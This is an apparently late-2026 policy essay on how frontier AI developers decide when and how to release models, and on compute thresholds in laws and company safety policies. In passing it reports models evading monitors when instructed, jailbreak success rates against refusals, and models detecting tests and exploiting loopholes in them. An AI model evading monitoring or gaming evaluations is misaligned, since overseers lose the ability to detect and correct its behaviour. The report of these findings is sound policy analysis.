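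On China, Amodei and Altman differ most about the value of a lead in AI. Amodei thinks that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. He therefore wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to their adversaries. Such controls would also make it safer for American companies to slow down. A six-week delay uses up about a fifth of the American lead over Chinese models, which Epoch AI estimates at seven months on average. Altman talks more about cooperation. He told Fortune that the United States and China should agree on safety rules while they compete. Amodei also favours talks with China, so the two differ in emphasis, but he would keep the export controls throughout.

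In the 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, only the embargo on advanced chips. He also thought that secrecy gave a company only a temporary advantage and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. A developer who believes this has little reason to keep its models closed to protect a lead.

Developers also have to estimate how much more dangerous a rival's model would be than their own, and they are poor judges of this. Suppose two companies each believe that the other's model would be 10 points more dangerous. If each has a 50% chance of being overtaken, both will keep going, although at least one of them must be wrong. Altman thought Google's AI would be more dangerous than his own, Amodei thought the same of OpenAI's, and Musk thought it of both, which suggests that this mistake is common.

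### Whether governments can regulate well

A developer that expects dangerous AI soon may also oppose a law because it expects the law to be bad. Amodei held a version of this view until 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need, and on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. Amodei says he saw this at Anthropic when the company wrote fixed requirements for future models into its own safety policy. Requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were missing. A company can rewrite its policy in a few weeks, but a legislature may take years to amend a law.

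This is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, and why Anthropic supported laws in 2025 that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. The abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding ways into computer systems, changed his mind. He now wants binding rules that can block a release, like those for aircraft. He thinks AI may later need stricter rules, like those for nuclear weapons materials, but doesn't want to write them yet.

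His short forecast makes this approach harder. If legislation takes several years and powerful AI is one or two years away, a law that waits for clear evidence will probably come too late. People who trust legislators more would have written the rules in 2024 and corrected them later. Musk supported SB 1047 for roughly that reason, saying that governments should regulate AI like any other product that could harm the public.

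Altman has changed his position more often. In May 2023 he asked the United States Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In September 2026 he said OpenAI should neither train nor release a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it. He expected very rapid progress on all three occasions. By 2025, DeepSeek had shown how close Chinese competitors were, and Washington had become hostile to AI regulation. Altman calls the 2026 Hugging Face attack OpenAI's biggest wake-up call.

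### Those who doubt that scaling is enough

Some prominent researchers reject the forecast itself. Sutskever told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the industry knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel a year later, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that an age of research had returned. He said that models did well on tests but generalised far worse than people, and he doubted that a hundred times the scale would fix that. He expected a machine that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has accordingly sold no products and spends its money on research, so it needs far less computing power than a company that also serves hundreds of millions of users.

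Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued for years that a system trained to predict text will never understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. He left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris company that raised about $1 billion to build models that learn from video and other sensory data. Because he doesn't expect language models to reach human intelligence, he considers most fears about them absurd and opposes rules that would restrict open weights.

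Sutton is the most surprising member of the group, since many people read *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for ever larger language models. In September 2025 he told Patel that language models only imitate what people write. He said they have no goals in the world and don't learn from the consequences of their actions, so he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. But he doesn't share LeCun's view that we shouldn't be planning for superhuman AI. He thinks that AI will eventually succeed humanity, that people should welcome this, and that calls for central control over AI come from fear.

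Events in 2026 have seriously weakened parts of this case. Systems built on language models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and neither result can be described as imitation of existing text. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell faster than in any earlier year. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says that OpenAI has "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they will reach general intelligence.

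That last claim is still a forecast, and some of the doubters' arguments still stand. The systems that made these discoveries relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from consequences, as Sutton recommends. However, developers apply it during training and mostly to tasks that a computer can check. OpenAI's lower losses followed two years of research, which fits Sutskever's account better than the idea that money and chips are enough. A proof is also weak evidence about whether a model could run a household or learn a new job over several months, the kind of ability that LeCun's company is working on.

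Their conclusions about policy have fared worse. LeCun's case against strict rules assumes that a system without human-like understanding can't be very dangerous. Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack are strong evidence against that, because attacking a computer network doesn't require a body or an understanding of the physical world. Regulators therefore have reason to act even if they are undecided about general intelligence.

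### Belief and commercial interest

Critics have a simpler explanation, that the leaders say what is good for business. Quartz described *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a "positioning statement" by a billionaire who asks society to restrain a technology that his company is racing to build. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it was using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. LeCun made the same accusation a month later and said the aim was to regulate open models out of existence.

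The rules that Amodei wants would help Anthropic in some ways. A large company can spread the cost of testing and auditing over billions in revenue, while a newcomer that has just crossed the compute threshold can't. His proposal would also let the authorities reverse a release. Anthropic can comply by switching a model off, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back. Export controls weaken Chinese competitors. A limit on capability could likewise preserve OpenAI's position if it took effect while OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI's talk of a pause also came at a convenient time because, as Siddiqui notes, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

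The leaders' defenders reply that the leaders held these beliefs before they had money at stake. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, when there was no market to protect. This is good evidence that he is sincere about the danger, though it doesn't show that self-interest plays no part in the rules he now favours.

Defenders can also point to sacrifices. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which an executive said would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Mowshowitz agrees that this was a real sacrifice. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The Adolescence of Technology*. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a higher share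 price, but it doesn't remove other motives to compete, such as influence and the satisfaction of being right.

Some of the sacrifices were also small. Anthropic announced its six-week delay ten days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised the money. Amodei says responsible practices help Anthropic recruit and sometimes win customers. If the Race to the Top works as he describes, the safer choice will often also be the more profitable one, and an outsider can't tell from such cases whether safety or profit is motivating the company.

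The accusation also applies to people who oppose regulation. Developers of open models save money if no law restricts open weights, and a company that is behind benefits from being free to catch up. LeCun now runs a start-up whose investors are betting that language models will fall short of expectations. Nearly every position in this dispute benefits somebody who holds it, so we can't tell who is right by looking at who profits. A more useful test is what a leader supports when it goes against the company's interests. By that test, the temporary pauses of 2026 count for less than support for rules the company couldn't later drop.

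Even without self-interest, selection could explain why these leaders think so much alike. People who doubted scaling in 2020 didn't leave their jobs to found companies that depended on it, and many who thought it too dangerous stayed away. Those who went ahead believed that it would work and that they could handle it better than others would. Their agreement about the future is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among people outside the industry.

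## When to release a model

After training a model, a developer has to decide who may use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, give it to selected partners, widen access in stages, or open it to everyone through an app or an API (a paid connection that other companies build into their software). It can also publish the weights, so anyone can run the model on their own computers.

| Option | Revenue | What the developer learns | Copying by rivals | Misuse |
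|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | none from customers | how the model behaves with its own staff | only through theft or leaks | by insiders, or by the model itself acting without permission |
| Selected partners | a few contracts | how a small group of experts uses it | only by partners | unlikely if the developer vets partners well |
| Staged release | rises with each stage | faults that it can fix before the next stage | easier with each stage | the developer can stop at any stage |
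| General access | highest | how millions of people use and attack it | by distillation from its answers | filters and bans stop some of it |
| Open weights | little from the model itself | what outside researchers find, but little about everyday use | free and complete | users can remove the safeguards |

A developer can reverse any of these choices except the last.

### GPT-2 and the argument for small steps

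OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release delayed public access to a model of that size by six months at most, because in August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

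Altman made the general case for gradual release in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He argued that if powerful AI arrives in small steps, people and institutions have time to see what it can do, adapt the economy and write rules, and the developer can correct its mistakes while the stakes are low. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. When it strengthened its safeguards against weapons-related requests in 2025, it expected new weaknesses to emerge and planned to use real-world experience to fix them.

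The frontier gains about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so if a company releases a model every three months, people see an improvement of three or four points each time. If it worked in private for three years and released only the result, they would face a jump of about 42 points, which is more than the gap of about 32 points between the first GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it had been too cautious with GPT-2 because it then expected general intelligence to arrive in one sudden step. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting its history. He said the release had been gradual and that OpenAI had shared what it learned at each stage. He worried more that OpenAI now wanted overwhelming evidence of danger before holding a model back.

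### How releases speed up the race

The comparison of small steps with one big jump assumes that AI progresses equally fast either way. Critics of gradual release doubt this, because each release shows rivals what is possible and brings in money for the next scale-up.

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced a competitor, Bard, in February 2023. Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began to offer it widely only in March 2023, when public models had nearly caught up with it.

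If gradual releases raise the pace of progress from 14 points a year to 20, the same 42 points take 25 months instead of 36. People get smaller steps but have 11 fewer months to adjust to them. Gradual release is worthwhile only if the benefit of practice with weaker models outweighs the lost time.

Altman's 2023 essay partly answers this by arguing that it is safer to develop powerful AI early, before a large stock of unused computing power builds up that could allow a sudden jump. That argument was more persuasive before OpenAI became one of the world's largest buyers of chips. A better reply is that a release now does less to alert rivals than ChatGPT did, since every large technology company is already spending heavily on AI. But revenue matters more than it used to, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn tens of billions of dollars a year from released models and have promised much of it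 to their compute suppliers.

Mowshowitz similarly objects to Anthropic's strategy, arguing that a company that races in order to set a good example leads others to race as well. He points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. Anthropic could therefore go back to releasing only models that its rivals have already matched, though it would lose some influence and a great deal of revenue.

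### Building in private until the end

When Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, he said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company that releases no models in the meantime gives competitors nothing to distil and has no customers pressing it for the next version.

Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, has no sales. Investors had reportedly provided about $3 billion by April 2025. At early 2026 prices, that would pay for six frontier training runs and leave nothing for salaries or experiments. The company's plan makes sense only if better ideas can replace most of the spending on scale, as Sutskever believes they can.

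Sutskever has since become less sure about the secrecy, and said in his 2025 interview with Patel that he now attached more importance to releasing AI gradually and in advance. He argued that aircraft and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, found failures and fixed them, and he couldn't think of a field of engineering that had made its products safe mostly by thinking about them. He also doubted that people could grasp what powerful AI means without seeing it. His concession is more persuasive than OpenAI's argument, because OpenAI earns money from every release and Sutskever's company was founded on a plan to avoid them.

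Investigators can learn from a plane crash because the rest of the world survives it. Gradual release likewise lets developers learn from a model's failures as long as people can recover from them, but it offers less protection against a first failure too large to correct.

### Publishing the weights

Meta's position on open weights has varied widely. In February 2023 it gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. That July it let most companies use Llama 2 commercially. A year later, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg explained that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost it little. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's, and argued that wide scrutiny makes software safer.

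In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The following April, Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. It may have withheld them for safety, but it may also have had financial reasons. Meta was spending far more on AI than in 2023, and competitors had benefited from the models it had released openly. DeepSeek, for example, had trained Llama models on reasoning generated by its own model and published the results in January 2025.

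Chinese developers have had more to gain from openness. Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, because its real advantage is its team, and that engineers like to see others build on their work. A company behind the frontier also gives up little by sharing its models. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese service can run an open Chinese model on their own machines.

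DeepSeek's success put pressure on American companies. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August the company released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version to be as good as possible at biological and cyber tasks, to estimate how capable a malicious user could make it. The test was sensible because users can remove an open model's refusals and filters.

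Defenders of open weights say a model should be judged by how much danger it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. By that standard, most open models have added little risk. But each release becomes one of the existing tools, so a long series of models could each pass the test and together create a serious danger. The defenders' other arguments are about power as much as safety. They point out that outside researchers can examine an open model without asking permission, and that no company can withdraw it from its users.

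In July 2026 nearly every major technology company signed an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Their case is strong for most models. It is weakest for models that can break into well-defended computer systems, because the first attackers may act before defenders have fixed any vulnerabilities.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected customers through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in their software first. OpenAI criticised the restriction, but by the end of the month it was limiting access to its own cyber model too, according to Clauday's *Sam Altman Eats His Words on Cyber Access*.

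A restricted release gives defenders only as much time as rivals need to catch up. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average. That lag would have given defenders until August, though it may be longer or shorter for hacking skill.

Anthropic waited only two months before widening access. On 9 June it opened Claude Fable 5, a Mythos model with additional safeguards, to everyone. Three days later a US government directive forced it to disable Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all customers, as SecurityBuzz's *Frontier AI Just Got a Kill Switch for Hackers* describes. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic brought both models back from 1 July with new limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

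OpenAI faced the same choice with GPT-6 Astra. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety policy. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. The delay put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage because Anthropic was already selling Fable 5, which Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) identifies as Astra's direct competitor.

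By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. As part of the evidence, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the time when testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve succeeded against the model itself, so OpenAI also relies on filters and checks on risky accounts.

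OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI wanted to give businesses a chance to address vulnerabilities first. But the model reached Business and Pro customers a day later (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and a day is too short to repair much software or learn much about a new model. The restriction on abilities mattered more than the delay. OpenAI reserved Astra's advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more defenders.

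Wide release also brings continuing costs. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with outside tools for unauthorised actions, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says comes at "significant compute cost". According to the same document, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often in tests, but monitoring, the second line of defence, became weaker just as the model became more dangerous.

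### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. The pause lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. Amodei wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is separate from the pretraining delay he announced in the same essay.

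Under this wording, Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, and it can give a new one to selected partners during a pause on general release, as it did with Mythos Preview. It also decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised this problem in September about that summer's temporary slowdowns, telling Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

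Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day it announced that it was pausing the release of its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors were reacting to the whole announcement, so the rise doesn't show that the pause costs Anthropic nothing. The cost will grow the longer OpenAI can sell newer models than Anthropic does.

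### Using a model before anyone else has it

Holding back a release need not slow a developer down, because its own researchers can still use the model. A strong internal model can write experiment code, produce training examples and help design its successor. Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report on Mythos Preview that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data while most customers had no access. Rivals can't query an unreleased model, so they can't distil it or use it to speed up their own research.

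In August Anthropic revealed a stronger example, Model 2. Its staff used the model heavily, but it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains during normal research. The model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month's progress. An outsider who saw only the general index would have missed most of the improvement that matters for building the next model.

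Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for keeping Model 2 internal, including specialisation, danger and a wish not to speed up others. Whatever the reason, Anthropic still got the model's benefits. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said that August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

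A developer that delays a release loses revenue and user feedback, which may slow its later progress. But it also avoids running the new model for customers, and any chips this frees can go to research.

Suppose a developer releases nothing for six months while its internal models improve at the usual 14 points a year. The gap between its best internal model and its best public one widens by 7 points. If using the internal models doubles the developer's pace, the gap widens by 14 points, a full year of ordinary progress. The public sees no difference between the two cases until the next release, which then brings the large jump that gradual release was supposed to prevent.

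Outsiders learn about internal models mostly when a company chooses to tell them. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and in it the company conceded that its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in capability. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). A model that never leaves the company, such as Model 2, would not reach that point.

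OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to treat internal use as a kind of release. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff may use them. Anthropic limited the internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and as a trial it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next. The frontier usually advances about half a point on the Epoch index in that time.

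## Laws and company policies with compute thresholds

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have used training compute to decide which models need attention. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, so a rule based on it can cover models that stay inside the company, which a rule that applies only on release would miss.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Scaling laws suggested that the largest training runs would produce the models most capable of doing harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the practical advantages of regulating by training compute. A developer can calculate the compute from its own plans. By the 6ND rule, a model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, so its developer knows months ahead that it will cross a 10^26 threshold. The company that rents out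 the chips can check the developer's figure without seeing any code or data. For example, 40,000 H100 chips running at 30% of their peak speed take about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer could stay under the threshold by using less compute, but it would normally get a weaker model.

A training run's cost also rises with its compute. If a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs $500 million, a run of 10^26 costs roughly $100 million and one of 10^25 roughly $10 million. Universities and most start-ups don't spend that much on a single run, so a compute threshold doesn't cover them, even without a separate exemption.

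### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to share the results of safety tests and describe how they protected the model's weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

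The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to pose systemic risk. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold.

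California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. RAISE originally also required that the model's compute cost more than $100 million, and it covered models distilled from such a model for more than $5 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier AI, and describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

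| Rule | Compute threshold | Size test for the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | none | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none | in force |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations | annual revenue above $500 million | in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 operations | annual revenue above $500 million | takes effect January 2027 |
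| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 operations | revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | bill in Congress, since revised |

The last row comes from the U.S. *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. Its strictest tier covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a September 2025 bill that also uses a 10^26 threshold. That bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only Congress could approve it.

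The strongest bills of late 2026 depend less on compute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A FLOP count could at most determine which models are evaluated, since a model's size alone doesn't show that it is dangerous. The SAFE AI Act would also let officials limit growth in capabilities or in the "inputs" to development, a power they could use to limit compute.

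The current federal scheme has no compute threshold. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI systems' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a system a "covered frontier model". Developers take part voluntarily, and the order prohibits using it to create a licensing requirement.

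### Compute triggers in company policies

Developers added compute thresholds to their own safety policies at about the same time. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required new tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Because that margin was larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, a model should not have been able to go from clearly safe to dangerous before the next test.

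OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose different multiples. The table converts them into time, assuming that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| First version of the policy | New tests after growth of | Time at tenfold annual growth | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 7.2 months | every 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | 3.6 months | a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 9.3 months | every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

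At that rate, Anthropic's testing schedule would have required a test well before its compute trigger did. The compute trigger mattered mainly when a much larger training run began.

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval to six months so that its staff could test more thoroughly. The February 2026 version of its policy replaced the trigger with risk reports every three to six months, plus a further assessment when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has covered each new frontier model it plans to release and some agents it uses only internally. Google DeepMind now regularly tests its models against early-warning levels that it sets below its critical levels. All three companies choose safeguards based on what a model can do.

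A compute multiple no longer worked well, mainly because Anthropic had estimated effective compute partly from a model's loss. A trigger tied to loss would have missed much of the improvement from reinforcement learning. But the replacement relies more on the company's judgement. Reasonable people could disagree, for example, about whether the uneven gains of Anthropic's Model 2 made it "significantly more capable".

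Another part of Anthropic's policy continued to use effective compute for a while. The 2024 version defined a dramatic acceleration of AI research as two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute ordinarily grew 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold (35²) in a year. OpenAI's corresponding threshold is based on time. It applies if AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's version is easier to understand, but it still requires a judgment about what counts as a generation.

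### How a threshold erodes

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose a law set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models of that size had a dangerous ability when it passed. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that efficiency doubles every eight to nine months. Taking 8.5 months, or 0.71 years, the compute needed for the same ability after t years is

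C = 10^26 × 2^(−t/0.71)

Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million at the start, and chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year:

| Years after the law | Compute for the same ability | Cost of the same ability | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $25 million | $67 million |
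| 2 | 1.4 × 10^25 | $6 million | $45 million |
| 3 | 5.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million | $30 million |
| 5 | 7.5 × 10^23 | $0.1 million | $14 million |

The law almost immediately stops covering new models with the dangerous ability if their developers use the better methods. After 28 months, those developers need only a tenth of the original compute. The estimates of efficiency gains in the section on leads range from about 1.9-fold to 3.5-fold a year, so a tenfold reduction could take between 22 and 43 months. After five years, the cost of training a model with the ability has fallen by a factor of almost 1,000, close to CNAS's projection.

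The table could even be too cautious for some developers. Magic spent $500,000 to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model. At $10 million for 10^25 FLOP, that buys about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU's presumption begins.

The last column shows the opposite problem, that a run at the threshold becomes affordable for more and more companies, including some whose models are years behind the frontier. In October 2026 David Sacks raised this objection to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which had a threshold of 10^25. He thought the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about the threshold, because a start-up could cross it for about $10 million at today's prices, and the price is falling.

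Although the draft's threshold was low, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then promised to revise it.

Lawmakers can't fix both problems by moving the threshold. Lowering it to keep covering models that have a dangerous ability would bring in even more small developers, and raising it to exclude those developers would exempt more of the dangerous models. The threshold should fall as methods improve if the law is meant to address a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, but rise with the frontier if the concern is models that can do things no earlier model could. Heim and Koessler add that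 raising the threshold may also make sense once experience shows that models of a given size are harmless, or once society has better defences.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the responsible official to consider gains in efficiency when setting the thresholds, but allows the official only to raise them. An official who found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP had become dangerous could not lower the threshold to cover them. That seems a mistake, since the same gains in efficiency that make a threshold burdensome also make it too high.

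### Ability that the count leaves out

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute toward thresholds. Fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and developers repeated it so often that tracking the total seemed impractical. The recommendation is less suitable now because reinforcement learning has become a large part of frontier training.

The newer SB 53 and July FRONTIER Act count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a recital in the EU Act also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. A hypothetical model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would be below 10^26 if regulators counted only pretraining, but above it under SB 53.

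Operations differ in how much ability they add, so counting all of them doesn't fully solve the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total could therefore perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 or more and still fall below the EU threshold.

Inference is harder to include, because most of it takes place after the developer has released the model and reported its training compute. Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far" to cover reasoning models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) discusses inference alongside fine-tuning, reusing an existing model and expanding a small model into a larger one. A developer might use any of these techniques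 for good technical reasons and avoid the threshold without trying to.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these criticisms but think they miss the purpose of a threshold. In their view, compute should only identify models that deserve a closer look, and the safeguards each model needs should then depend on test results. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation. Effective compute, ability and estimated risk would all indicate danger better, but they are much harder to measure, and a regulator needs a number early.

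Using a compute threshold as a first filter, then looking more closely at the models it catches, is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers too much. It is weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model, because then nobody takes the closer look. A threshold can miss such models because training compute is a poor indicator of how well a developer has secured a model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than American models.

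The EU can correct both kinds of error, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can add a model below the threshold. California has no comparable power to add individual models. From 2027, its Department of Technology must report each year on whether the definitions need updating, but the legislature would have to make any changes. Meanwhile, at CNAS's rate, efficiency multiplies by about 2.7 each year.

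### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute thresholds do, and Executive Order 14409 uses them for hacking. They can cover small models and take account of reinforcement learning and long reasoning. But a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a test for one danger can miss another. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

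Secret tests also make the rules less predictable, since a developer can calculate how many FLOP it used but can't be sure how its model will do on a classified benchmark. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging models (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Publishing the tests would reduce this uncertainty, but it would also help developers train models to pass them and might show attackers which abilities matter most.

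Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the main rules should apply to whole companies instead of individual models. One possible test is whether a company spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a rule covers every model a company builds, including internal ones, and the experiments and reinforcement learning behind them. It also lets regulators examine the company's security and management, which affect all its models. A company that finds a more efficient method remains covered unless it also cuts its spending below the threshold.

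A spending threshold could also miss dangerous models, because a small company with unusually good methods, as Magic appears to be, could build one for far less than $1 billion. Accountants would have to separate frontier research from ordinary software work, and companies near the limit would have a reason to label some of their research as ordinary work.

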